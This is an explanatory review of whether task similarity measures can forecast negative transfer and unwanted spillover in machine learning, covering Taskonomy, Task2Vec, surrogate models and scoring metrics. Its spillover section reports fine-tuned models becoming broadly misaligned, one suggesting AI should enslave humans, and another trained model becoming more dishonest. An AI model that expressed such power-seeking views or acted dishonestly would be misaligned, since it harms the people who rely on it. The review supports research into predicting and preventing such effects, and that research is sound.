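# Can task similarity measures forecast negative transfer and unwanted spillover?

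## What are negative transfer and spillover, and what counts as forecasting them?

Transfer learning reuses what a machine-learning model has learned on one task to help it with another. In *When Multi-Task Learning Works*, Wu, Zhang and Ré give the example of a network that has learned to recognise cats and then helps to find leopards. But training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer, or change behaviour that nobody meant to change, which is called spillover. People usually discover these effects only after training and testing the model. A similarity measure is a number computed to show how alike two tasks or datasets are. Researchers have proposed many, and one hope is that a low value would predict harm before training starts. Whether it can depends on what counts as harm and what counts as a forecast.

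### Transfer gain and negative transfer

The source task is the task that a model trains on, and the target task is the one on which researchers measure the effect of that training. The transfer gain compares two results on the target:

transfer gain = performance on the target with the source training − performance on the target without it

Negative transfer is a transfer gain below zero. If a model scores 70% on the target task when trained on that task alone, and 66% when trained on the source task first, the transfer gain is −4 points. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides this difference by the score without source training, which would turn −4 points into −5.7%. Dividing keeps the sign but makes gains look large when the starting score is low.

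*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits the discovery of negative transfer to Rosenstein and colleagues, who concluded that transfer may hinder performance "if the tasks are too dissimilar". Most similarity measures rest on the same hypothesis, that dissimilarity between tasks causes the harm.

In 2018, Wang, Dai and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. They pointed out that the comparison has to hold the learning algorithm fixed. If a transfer method does worse than the best available method that uses only target data, the fault may lie with the method rather than the source. Their definition uses expected error instead of performance, so a positive "negative transfer gap" means harm, the reverse of the sign convention above. They also noted that the outcome depends on the number of labelled target examples. Almost any source helps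 when there are none, because the model without source training is weak, but even a slightly different source can hurt when there are plenty. The same pair of tasks can therefore have a positive gain in one project and a negative gain in another, and a number computed from the pair alone cannot match both.

The phrase "without it" means something different in each of the three settings in which researchers measure transfer.

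In sequential training, a model learns the source task and then the target task, and is compared with a model that learned only the target. In *TaskWeb*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) ran about 25,000 such transfers among 22 language tasks. They trained a model on all the source data, then on 1,000 examples of the target, and repeated the process with eight random seeds. One set of multiple-choice common-sense questions helped with another, as one would expect, but questions about social situations also helped a model judge whether one sentence follows from another, though the two tasks look unrelated. Of 210 pairs of tasks, only 97 had the same sign in both directions. In the other 113, transfer helped in one direction and hurt in the other. Many similarity measures are symmetric and give one number for both directions. With a single cut-off for harm, such a measure could have predicted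 the sign correctly for at most 73% of the transfers between these pairs.

In sequential training, *backward transfer* is the change in performance on an old task after the model learns a new one, and *forward transfer* is the effect on tasks still to come. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) equates negative backward transfer with forgetting. Definitions of forward transfer vary, and some cannot show harm. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious code, computes it as the average accuracy on tasks not yet trained, without subtracting a baseline, so the score cannot be negative.

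In multi-task learning, one model learns several tasks at once, and researchers compare it with a model that learns the target task alone. A task's loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. In the common design that Wu and colleagues describe, the tasks share a central module and training lowers the sum of their losses. The gradient of a task's loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. A step that lowers one task's loss may raise another's, and several forecasting methods look for this conflict. Other methods compare representations, the vectors of internal activations that a model produces for its inputs. Transfer depends on both the tasks' rules and their data. In a toy example from Wu and colleagues, two candidate partner tasks have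 the same decision boundary and differ only in where their data lie, and training with them can help or hurt the original task depending on how much data falls along the boundary. Transfer also depends on the size of the shared module. A very large module can memorise each task separately, so nothing transfers, while in a very small one the tasks interfere.

The last setting is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The model usually isn't trained on the target task, and its performance on that task is compared with its performance before fine-tuning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Its score on MATH500, a mathematics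 test, rose from 60.4 to 85.0, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, a transfer gain of −26.9 points.

### Spillover and the insecure-code experiment

Spillover is a change in a behaviour that the training did not target. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version of the work, the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment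 for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed dataset.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts of their own and found the effect again in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points. They then tried twelve open models. Only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more with one of the two. Predicting from the GPT-4o result that insecure code would cause broad misalignment in these twelve models would have been wrong for most of them.

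Control runs matter as much as the choice of questions, because any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four model families on insecure code and, separately, on a matched set of secure code. They then scored the models' answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
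|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

In the two GPT models, the whole fall is due to the insecure code. In Qwen3, about a third of the fall also appears after fine-tuning on harmless data. That part is drift, the change in behaviour that fine-tuning causes whatever it targets, and a forecaster could predict it without knowing anything about the dataset.

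Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give a formula for spillover between traits such as honesty or power-seeking. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the model's score on B after training for A, minus its score on B before. A transfer gain has the same form, but its sign needs no interpretation because more accuracy is always better, whereas a change in a trait counts as harm only once someone has said which direction is unwelcome.

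Spillover also occurs outside laboratory demonstrations. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt et al., 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7. Nothing in the dataset marked it as risky, but after deployment it was found to have made the model more dishonest. Some researchers think such effects may be foreseeable, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tries to predict emergent misalignment from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

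### What a forecast has to do

An out-of-sample forecast is a prediction fixed in advance for tasks, datasets or models that were not used to build or tune the predictor. Much of what is called prediction does not meet this standard. In *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of similarity measures for reinforcement learning (training by reward), Visús, García and Fernández (2021) asked for measures that can be computed before the transfer, or at least during it. Most performance-based measures did not qualify because they are available only after learning is over. The measured transfer gain is in a sense the best possible measure of similarity, but it is useless as a forecast. A milder form of the same fault is to look at the outcomes first and then choose the network layer or cut-off that would have predicted them best.

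A forecast of harm must also get the sign of the effect right. Much of the older work aimed instead to pick a good source task from a list. Vu and colleagues judged their method by how highly it ranked the best source and by a score that rewards placing good sources near the top. Screening for harm depends entirely on the bottom of the list and the point where gains turn into losses, which hardly matter for picking a good source.

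One simple baseline is to predict that nothing bad will happen. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which forecasters predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as deception, by more than the model's ordinary drift. The failure appeared in about 22% of cases in their test set, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time. A stronger baseline uses each failure's base rate, which is how often it occurred in earlier training runs regardless of the dataset. For ordinary transfer, the size of the source dataset can be a baseline. Vu and colleagues found that the two largest sources were the best choice for seven of eleven classification targets when all the data were available, though for only four when target data were scarce. For spillover, Hunter and colleagues use drift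 as a baseline, predicting the effect on a trait from its average change when they train for other traits. Another baseline is the judgement of a person who reads the data. Ye and colleagues tested this on 64 datasets. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers picked out a behaviour that the data induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A successful forecast is stronger evidence when the test differs more from the cases used to build the predictor. The easiest test is a new pair of known tasks. If the training data paired source A with other targets and target B with other sources, the predictor can do well just by learning that A helps most targets and that B is easy to improve, even if it has learned nothing about how A and B relate. Biologists who predict interactions between proteins met this problem earlier. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding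 for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that separates test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither appeared in the training set. Scores tend to be higher when the members of a test pair appeared in training, as *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* notes for genes.

Forecasting is harder when the task is new. For each target task in turn, Kim and colleagues hid every measured transfer into it and gave their predictor 32 examples of the task. Only the target was new, since the predictor still had data on how each source had affected other tasks. Forecasting is harder still when the model is new, as the twelve open models trained on insecure code illustrate. Chen and colleagues combine the two difficulties by holding out the five most capable of their 17 models and testing on datasets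 that are new to the forecaster. This resembles the position of a developer about to train a stronger model than before.

A new training method can make a forecast wrong even when the model and the problems stay the same. Huan and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Its score for following instructions rose from 69.2 to 70.0, whereas imitation had lowered it to 42.3. The transfer gain changed from negative to positive, but a similarity measure computed from the two sets of problems would have been the same in both cases. The order of difficulty is only rough, though. When Kim and colleagues replaced full fine-tuning with a lighter method that trains fewer weights, the pattern of transfers changed less than when they replaced one type of model with another.

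### Scoring a forecast

Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. The usual version is Spearman's rho. With n items and no ties, where d is the difference between an item's predicted and actual rank,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

An invented example shows how a high rank correlation can hide a failure to detect negative transfer. Nine of ten source tasks have transfer gains from +9 down to +1, and the tenth has a gain of −5. A similarity measure orders the nine helpful sources correctly but ranks the harmful one fifth, giving the list +9, +8, +7, +6, −5, +5, +4, +3, +2, +1, from most to least similar. The harmful source is five places too high, which adds 25 to the sum of squared rank differences, and the five sources below it are each one place too low, which adds 5. Spearman's rho is therefore 1 − 180/990,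 or 0.82. Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, is 0.78. Most papers would report either figure as a strong result, but a developer who rejected the less similar half of the list would throw out five helpful sources and keep the only harmful one.

AUROC shows the failure. It is the chance that a forecaster scores a random harmful case as riskier than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If lower similarity means higher risk, the harmful source looks riskier than four of the nine harmless ones, so the AUROC is 4/9, or 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The two scores can also disagree in the other direction. A measure that ranked the harmful source last but put the nine helpful ones in exactly the wrong order would have a rho of −0.45 and a perfect AUROC of 1. With a single harmful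 case, the AUROC is a crude estimate. A trustworthy one needs many harmful cases, which studies of transfer often lack.

AUROC still measures only how well a forecaster ranks cases. Acting on a forecast requires a cut-off, and balanced accuracy scores the resulting decisions. It averages the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases let through. In the ten-source example, letting every source through is right nine times out of ten, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Chen and colleagues correct for the imbalance in a similar way, by resampling their test cases until half are harmful.

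Some forecasters give probabilities, which allow a stricter test. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Where harm occurs in 22% of cases, saying 22% every time scores about 0.17, so a score below 0.25 does not show that a forecaster can distinguish one dataset from another. That constant forecast is also well calibrated, meaning that about 22% of the cases given a 22% chance of harm turn out harmful. A forecaster therefore needs both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Most similarity measures cannot be checked for calibration as they stand, because a distance of 0.3 is not a probability until someone has fitted a conversion on past outcomes. That conversion depends on how common harm was among those outcomes, and it can badly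 mislead a screen where harm is rare.

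## Do measured transfers in Taskonomy predict transfers not yet measured?

*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) tested every pair in a collection of 26 computer-vision tasks to find how training on one task affects another, and turned the results into a map of which tasks help which. Later researchers have used distances on that map as a measure of task similarity. But the map records outcomes already measured, and it becomes a forecast only when applied to new tasks, new images or a new way of training. Its rankings carried over well to new images, but they were almost useless for predicting what happens when a model is trained on two tasks together. Models fitted to the results of many trial runs have since made better predictions, though mainly for new combinations of tasks that the trial runs already covered.

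### How Taskonomy builds its map

The 26 tasks range from finding edges to recognising what kind of scene a picture shows, and include estimating depth and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). Four tasks, such as adding colour to a grey image, serve only as sources. The other 22 are both sources and targets. The dataset has 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, and every image has a label for every task. Because all the tasks use the same images, differences between source and target pictures cannot explain why a transfer succeeds or fails.

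Zamir and colleagues first trained a separate network for each task on 120,000 images. Each network has an encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into an answer. To measure transfer from a source task to a target task, they froze the source's encoder and trained a small new network, on at most 16,000 images, to produce the target's answers from the source's representations. They kept this transfer network small so that it could succeed only if the source's representation already held the needed information in an accessible form. There were 550 source-target pairs, with 25 possible sources for each of 22 targets. They also trained transfer networks that use several sources at once. There were too many combinations to try them all, so they mostly combined each target's five best individual sources. Training the roughly 3,000 transfer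 networks took 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

The losses from these runs are not comparable across targets, since an error in depth and an error in naming a scene have different units. Zamir and colleagues therefore compared the sources with one another. For each target and each pair of sources i and j, they calculated a ratio on held-out test images:

ratio(i, j) = share of images on which i gives the better result / share on which j does

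If source A beats source B on 80% of the images, the ratio is 4. The ratios for one target form a matrix. Its principal eigenvector, scaled to sum to 1, gives each source a score. With only A and B, the matrix has the rows (1, 4) and (1/4, 1), and the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. With many sources, the pairwise ratios are never perfectly consistent, so the eigenvector gives scores that fit them approximately. Stacking the scores for all the targets gives the affinity matrix.

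This normalisation removes the information most needed to forecast harm, which is whether a source makes a target better or worse. Every score is positive and the scores for each target sum to 1, so if all 25 sources made a target worse, the least harmful would still get the top score. Zamir and colleagues also measured the share of test images on which a transfer network beats a network trained from scratch on the same data. This is closer to a transfer gain, but they used it to evaluate the map, not to build it.

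The last step is to choose which tasks to train fully when there is only enough money to label data for some of them. An integer program, a method for optimising a set of yes-or-no choices, selects the transfers with the highest total affinity, weighted by how much the user cares about each target. Each target must either receive exactly one transfer or be fully trained itself, the sources of every chosen transfer must be trained, and the total cost must stay within the budget. With this method, learning ten tasks took about two-thirds less labelled data than training each one separately, with nearly the same performance.

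A clustering algorithm builds the similarity tree from the same matrix. Each source task has a column of scores for how useful it is to every target, and the algorithm joins the tasks with the most similar columns. Tasks about two-dimensional image features, three-dimensional shape, simple geometry and meaning fall on separate branches, as expected. But neighbours on the tree help the same targets and do not necessarily help each other. The tree is also symmetric, so it cannot show that surface normals helped with depth more than depth helped with surface normals, even though normals can be calculated from depth.

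### Tests on new tasks and new images

Zamir and colleagues tested the method on new tasks by withholding one task's fully trained network at a time and using the method to choose the best sources for that task. The chosen sources beat both training from scratch and features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They often did better on around 40% of test images than a network trained on 120,000 labelled images of the target task. However, before choosing, the method used 16,000 labelled images of each "new" task to train transfer networks from the available sources. The test therefore shows that measurements made with relatively little data lead to good choices, but it doesn't show that the measurements can be skipped. In another test, the map's choices easily beat random assignments of sources to targets, but that test also compared transfers within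 the same collection of tasks.

Zamir and colleagues came closest to testing an out-of-sample forecast when they repeated transfers on new images. They ranked source tasks by how well they transferred to scene recognition and object recognition on their own dataset, then measured the same transfers on two public datasets, Places and ImageNet. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings was 0.86 on Places and 0.82 on ImageNet. These correlations are high, but they cover only two targets, both classification tasks, and the researchers kept only categories likely to occur in their own indoor images. The source tasks were unchanged, and the correlations do not show whether any of them harmed performance on the target.

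The map also changed very little when they varied network size by a factor of four and the amount of data used to train transfers by a factor of sixteen. They still warned that the results are "in principle model and data specific".

### From transfer to joint training

*Taskonomy* freezes the source's encoder, so a target can fail to use what the source has learned, but the two never compete for shared weights as they do in multi-task learning. In 2020 Trevor Standley, Zamir and others studied which tasks to train together, using five tasks from the *Taskonomy* dataset, and found that the transfer affinities did not carry over to joint training. A task could help a partner that harmed it. *It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Standley's team also found that tasks could cooperate in one setting but compete when the amount of data or the size of the model changed.

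Azorin and colleagues then ran a benchmark on the same five tasks, with about 726,000 images from 73 buildings. They trained one network for each task and one for each of the ten pairs. Each pair's network had twice the capacity of a single-task network, so it matched the total capacity of two separate networks. They measured transfer gain as the fall in loss from single-task to joint training, divided by the joint-training loss. Each figure below is the percentage gain for the column's task when trained with the row's task.

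| Trained with | Segmentation | Keypoints | Edges | Depth | Normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | – | −11.8 | −10.2 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Keypoints | −6.7 | – | −8.7 | −9.9 | −13.9 |
| Edges | −22.0 | +1.3 | – | −8.2 | +2.2 |
| Depth | +18.0 | −3.8 | +16.7 | – | −6.4 |
| Normals | +50.2 | +29.6 | +78.1 | −0.5 | – |

Twelve of the twenty gains are negative. Azorin and colleagues compared all twenty with six scores. The first is the distance between two tasks on the *Taskonomy* tree. Attribution similarity measures whether two single-task networks rely on the same parts of an image, and representation similarity measures whether they treat the same images as alike. Label injection measures how much a network improves when it receives the correct answer to the partner task as an extra input. The remaining two scores use gradients from joint training. In the table, the Pearson correlation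 shows how closely score and gain follow a straight line over all twenty cases, and Kendall's tau is averaged over the five targets. The AUROC for detecting a negative gain is calculated from the scores and gains that Azorin and colleagues list for each pair.

| Score | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the *Taskonomy* tree | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Attribution similarity | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
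| Representation similarity | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Label injection | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Gradient transference | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

With only five tasks these figures are rough, but tree distance is clearly a poor predictor of gain. Edges and keypoints are the closest of the ten pairs on the tree, yet training with keypoints made edge detection 8.7% worse, while training with the more distant surface normals improved it by 78.1%. All four partners made depth estimation worse, which the tree does not show, even though closeness and gain have a correlation of 0.90 when depth is the target.

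Label injection did best, and unlike most of the others it has a natural zero point. Its sign matched the sign of the gain in 14 of the 20 cases, whereas always predicting harm would be right in 12. However, it requires a new network for each ordered pair of tasks. By Azorin and colleagues' formula, this takes exactly as much training as measuring the joint gains directly, so there would be little reason to use it as a forecast.

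Each source task's average effect on its targets is a simpler explanation for much of the table. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), which measures transfers across tasks and languages in fine-tuned language models, calls this average a donor score. Surface normals are by far the best donor in the vision table, with an average gain of 39%. A rule that normals help and every other partner hurts would get 14 of the 20 signs right, as many as label injection, while ignoring how any two tasks relate. But nobody could have known that rule without the results.

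### Predicting untried combinations

With more than two tasks, the number of possible combinations soon makes exhaustive testing impossible. Standley's team estimated the effect of a group by averaging the effects of its pairs. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, instead trained on random groups and fitted a simple formula to the results. For one target task, let f(S) be the target's loss after joint training with a set S of source tasks. The surrogate model, a cheap stand-in for actual training, predicts this loss as a sum:

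g(S) = sum of θ(i) over every source i in S

The scores θ minimise the average squared difference between g(S) and f(S) over the random sets already tried. The formula forecasts negative transfer for a new set if the scores of its sources add up to more than the loss of a model trained on the target alone. Suppose this loss is 0.50 and sources A, B and C have scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.33. The formula predicts a loss of 0.44 for A with B, which is an improvement, and 0.53 for A with C, which is negative transfer. The scores are valid only for sets of the size used in fitting, two in this example, because each score includes a share of the target's ordinary loss.

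Unlike the affinity matrix, this method has a break-even point and allows for the presence of other sources, but it requires trial runs. Li, Nguyen and Zhang found that eight runs per source task were enough. Their largest group of experiments used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, treating each state as a separate task. For each target state, they trained 400 models on random sets of five from the 50 possible sources. Testing every set of any size would have taken more than a thousand trillion runs. The total computing time was at most 145 GPU hours, and on two text datasets they cut the time to roughly a tenth by using less data and stopping training early.

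On 100 sets not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average Spearman's rho of 0.8 with the actual results over 16 targets. For the sign of the transfer, the paper reports an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of all such cases that are flagged. It averaged 0.82 for four target states and 0.8 for ten other targets. F1 was computed for whichever outcome was rarer, help or harm, so flagging every set would have scored at most 0.67. The predictions are therefore informative about sign, though 0.82 is not the share of harmful sets they caught. A holdout of 100 sets was also used to choose the set size, which may inflate the results slightly.

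The main results use the classification margin, which is the probability a model gives to the right answer minus the highest probability it gives to a wrong one. The forecasts were much weaker for accuracy, which is often what a developer wants to know. On two of the target states, rho was 0.86 for the margin, 0.61 for the usual loss and 0.34 for accuracy.

In a follow-up, *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) used one batch of training runs for many target tasks. Each task was to predict which users of a social network belong to one of 100 communities. They trained on 2,000 random sets of tasks and defined the affinity of task j to task i as the average result on i over all the sets that contain both. They then used the affinities to fit a classifier of harmful sets for each target. On 500 new sets, the classifiers had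 an F1 above 0.8. This is hard to judge without the base rate, since flagging every set would also score 0.8 if two-thirds were harmful. In a more informative comparison with older methods, scores based on pairs of tasks became worse at detecting harm as the sets grew towards 20 tasks, while the new affinities stayed accurate.

The same experiments show why measuring pairs of tasks is not enough to predict how several sources will affect a target together. Li, Ju and colleagues took one target and added only sources that had each helped it individually, but performance began to fall after more than two additions. For one harmful pair, they widened the network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer, and the harm remained. Zhang, in *Towards a Foundation of Multitask Learning*, gives a case in which a source lowers the target's error on its own but raises it when a particular harmful source is also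 present. A surrogate that only adds up scores gives the helpful source the same effect in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding a term for each pair of sources would fix this, but the number of training runs would grow with the square of the number of tasks.

Recent work has applied these methods to language models. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses gradients to estimate the results of fine-tuning on different combinations of datasets, without training a model on each one. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) fits a transfer map for adapting a language model to a specialised collection of texts, such as neuroscience papers. With about two dozen fine-tuning runs, the map predicted accuracy on unseen mixtures of training tasks with less than half the error of a baseline that ignored the mixture. In the neuroscience experiments, one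 type of task cancelled most of the benefit of the others on two of three reasoning targets.

That map held across two families of models and a 53-fold range of sizes, a better result than the earlier vision experiments would suggest. A developer might therefore measure transfers on a small model and use them for a large one. But the map changed when the collection of texts changed, even though the types of task stayed the same. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) suggests a reason. It fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time and found gains and losses on seemingly unrelated tasks. It traced some of these effects to the length of the answers in the training data or to an uneven mix of labels. These features belong to the dataset rather than the task, so a table made with one mathematics dataset may be wrong for another. A surrogate model has no score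 for a source that was in none of the trial runs, so forecasting that source's effects requires a measure that can be computed from the new dataset itself.

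## Does Task2Vec distance show which source task will do harm?

There is almost no evidence that Task2Vec distances separate harmful source tasks from helpful ones. Task2Vec turns a dataset into a list of numbers without any trial transfers, so it can be used on a source task that nobody has tried before. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *TASK2VEC*, designed it to choose a pretrained network for a new image task, and other researchers have adapted it to text. Choosing sources by Task2Vec distance usually works better than choosing at random, but the closest source can still do harm, and simpler measures have often matched or beaten Task2Vec on text.

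### How Task2Vec describes a task

Task2Vec measures every task with the same image-recognition network, called the probe network. Achille and colleagues used a ResNet-34, a standard design, already trained on ImageNet. For each task, they kept the probe's internal weights fixed and trained only a new final layer, the classifier, which turns the probe's representation of an image into a label. They then measured how much the predictions depended on each internal weight. If a small change to a weight barely alters the predictions, that weight matters little for the task.

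The Fisher information matrix captures this sensitivity. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, and let g be the list of slopes of log p(y|x), one for each weight. Then

F = average of g gᵀ over the task's images, with each label y drawn from the network's own predictions

The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to use. Achille and colleagues keep only the diagonal, where the entry for weight i is the average of g(i)². They then average these entries within each filter, a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern. The resulting vector has one number per filter, however many images or labels the task has.

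This estimate is noisy when there are few images, so Task2Vec adds random noise to the weights and learns how much each filter can tolerate, with a penalty that pulls every filter towards a default value. A task that is trivial or has too few examples stays at the default, called the trivial embedding. Difficult tasks tend to have larger numbers because images with uncertain predictions count most. With two labels, an image's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to one of the labels. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

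The symmetric distance between tasks with vectors A and B is

d(A, B) = cosine distance between A/(A + B) and B/(A + B)

where the division is done filter by filter, so that filters with large values do not dominate. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose the probe has only two filters, A is (8, 2) and B is (2, 3). Dividing both by their sum, (10, 5), gives (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). The angle between these is 45 degrees, its cosine is 0.707, and the distance is 0.293.

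This distance ignores the fact that training on a large, varied task such as ImageNet often helps more than training on a closely related but simple one. The asymmetric distance therefore subtracts a term for the complexity of the source, measured by its distance from the trivial embedding:

d(A → B) = d(A, B) − α × d(A, trivial)

Achille and colleagues set α to 0.15. If the trivial embedding in the example is (2, 2), A is 0.193 away from it and B is 0.020 away. The distance from A to B is then 0.293 − 0.15 × 0.193 = 0.264, and the distance from B to A is 0.290. A looks like the better source because it is the more complex task.

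Neither distance has a threshold that separates helpful source tasks from harmful ones, and the distances between real datasets can be very similar. In *Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning*, Grobelnik and Vanschoren (2022) computed symmetric distances between five image datasets. The distances ranged from 0.014, between textures and a small version of ImageNet, to 0.025, between textures and aircraft. Birds were 0.017 from flowers and 0.020 from aircraft. These figures rank the pairs, but they don't show whether training on aircraft would make a bird classifier worse.

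### Choosing a pretrained network

Achille and colleagues computed vectors for 1,460 tasks, including identifying species within a biological order and recognising attributes of clothing. Species tasks that were close by Task2Vec distance also tended to be close on the tree of life, although they show this in a plot and give no correlation coefficient. The vectors also distinguished tasks that use the same images. The tasks of recognising jeans, denim and ripped clothing were close together, whereas a measure based on the images alone put all the clothing tasks in one cluster.

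The main test was to choose a network for a new task, called the target. The candidates, called experts, were trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on another task. For each target, Achille and colleagues trained a classifier on top of every expert, except any trained on the target's own data, to find the one with the lowest error. The table shows how much higher the error was, on average, when they chose an expert by a method that needed less computation.

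| Method of choosing | Species and bird tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random expert | +59.5% | +112.5% |
| Always the plain ImageNet network | +30.2% | +75.7% |
| Symmetric Task2Vec distance | +42.5% | +40.3% |
| Asymmetric Task2Vec distance | +10.0% | +29.2% |

On the species and bird tasks, the nearest expert by symmetric distance did worse than the plain ImageNet network. The plain network is the starting point before any source training, so the source rated most similar caused negative transfer on average. Achille and colleagues suggest that experts trained on very similar tasks may be too simple to transfer well. Adding the complexity term fixed most of the problem, but they found the best α in these same experiments, so the asymmetric results are not a pure out-of-sample forecast. The choice of probe also mattered. With VGG-13, an older type of network, the increase on the species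 and bird tasks was 38.0% instead of 10.0%.

Like other tests of source selection, this one does not show whether a measure can identify harmful sources. Most experts did about as well as the plain network or worse, while a few did much better, so a measure can succeed by finding those few even if it ranks the rest at random. Achille and colleagues also defined their own version of the transfer gain but did not report how often Task2Vec correctly predicts the sign of that gain.

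It is also unclear how much the Fisher information adds to a simple comparison of images. *Model Selection with Model Zoo via Graph Learning* (2024) used both Task2Vec and vectors that ignore the labels in a system that predicts which pretrained model will suit a dataset. It found only slight differences between them on most datasets.

### Fisher embeddings for language tasks

Vu and colleagues adapted the method to 33 language tasks. They fine-tuned all of BERT, an early language model, on each task before computing the Fisher diagonal, whereas Task2Vec leaves the probe unchanged. They also used the true training labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. For comparison, they measured text similarity by averaging BERT's representations of each dataset's text, without using the labels.

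The table gives the average rank each method assigned to the source that was actually best among 32 candidates, when the sources had all their data and the targets had 1,000 examples. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing would average 16.5.

| Target tasks | Dataset size | Text similarity | Fisher embedding | Text and Fisher combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
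| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Sequence labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The Fisher embedding clearly beat text similarity only in sequence labelling, where a model labels each word, for example with its part of speech. Many of the sequence-labelling datasets come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text, so text similarity groups them together regardless of their labels. The Fisher embedding placed two part-of-speech tasks close together even though their texts came from different sources.

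Both measures missed some of the surprising transfers. For example, DROP, a test of reasoning about paragraphs, gained most from sequence-labelling tasks when data were scarce. Vu and colleagues report that the top choice "generally" led to positive transfer, but they don't count the exceptions. They also chose not to use Spearman's rho because it penalises mistakes at the top and bottom of a ranking equally, and they cared mostly about the top.

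Computing Fisher embeddings takes extra time after training. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reusing numbers already stored by Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to adjust its step sizes. This average resembles the Fisher diagonal, except that Adam averages the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them and includes gradients from earlier in training. Computing the Fisher embeddings for 22 language tasks took 14.4 hours, while loading Adam's running averages took less than a tenth of a second.

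They compared the two versions by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across targets of 1 divided by the rank given to the best source. If a version ranks the best source first for one target and fourth for another, it scores (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

| Targets and candidate sources | Fisher | Adam's record | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 10 sources of the same type | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
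| Classification, all 21 sources | 0.312 | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| Question answering, 10 sources of the same type | 0.460 | 0.563 | 0.319 |
| Question answering, all 21 sources | 0.350 | 0.301 | 0.154 |

The version that uses Adam's record did better than the Fisher version among tasks of the same type, but worse across all 21 sources. Both beat dataset size, but that is a weak baseline here, since random guessing would score about 0.29 with 10 sources and 0.17 with 21. With all 21 sources, the two versions ranked the best source between sixth and ninth on average. The Adam version takes less compute and is therefore a reasonable substitute for the original, but neither identifies the best source reliably.

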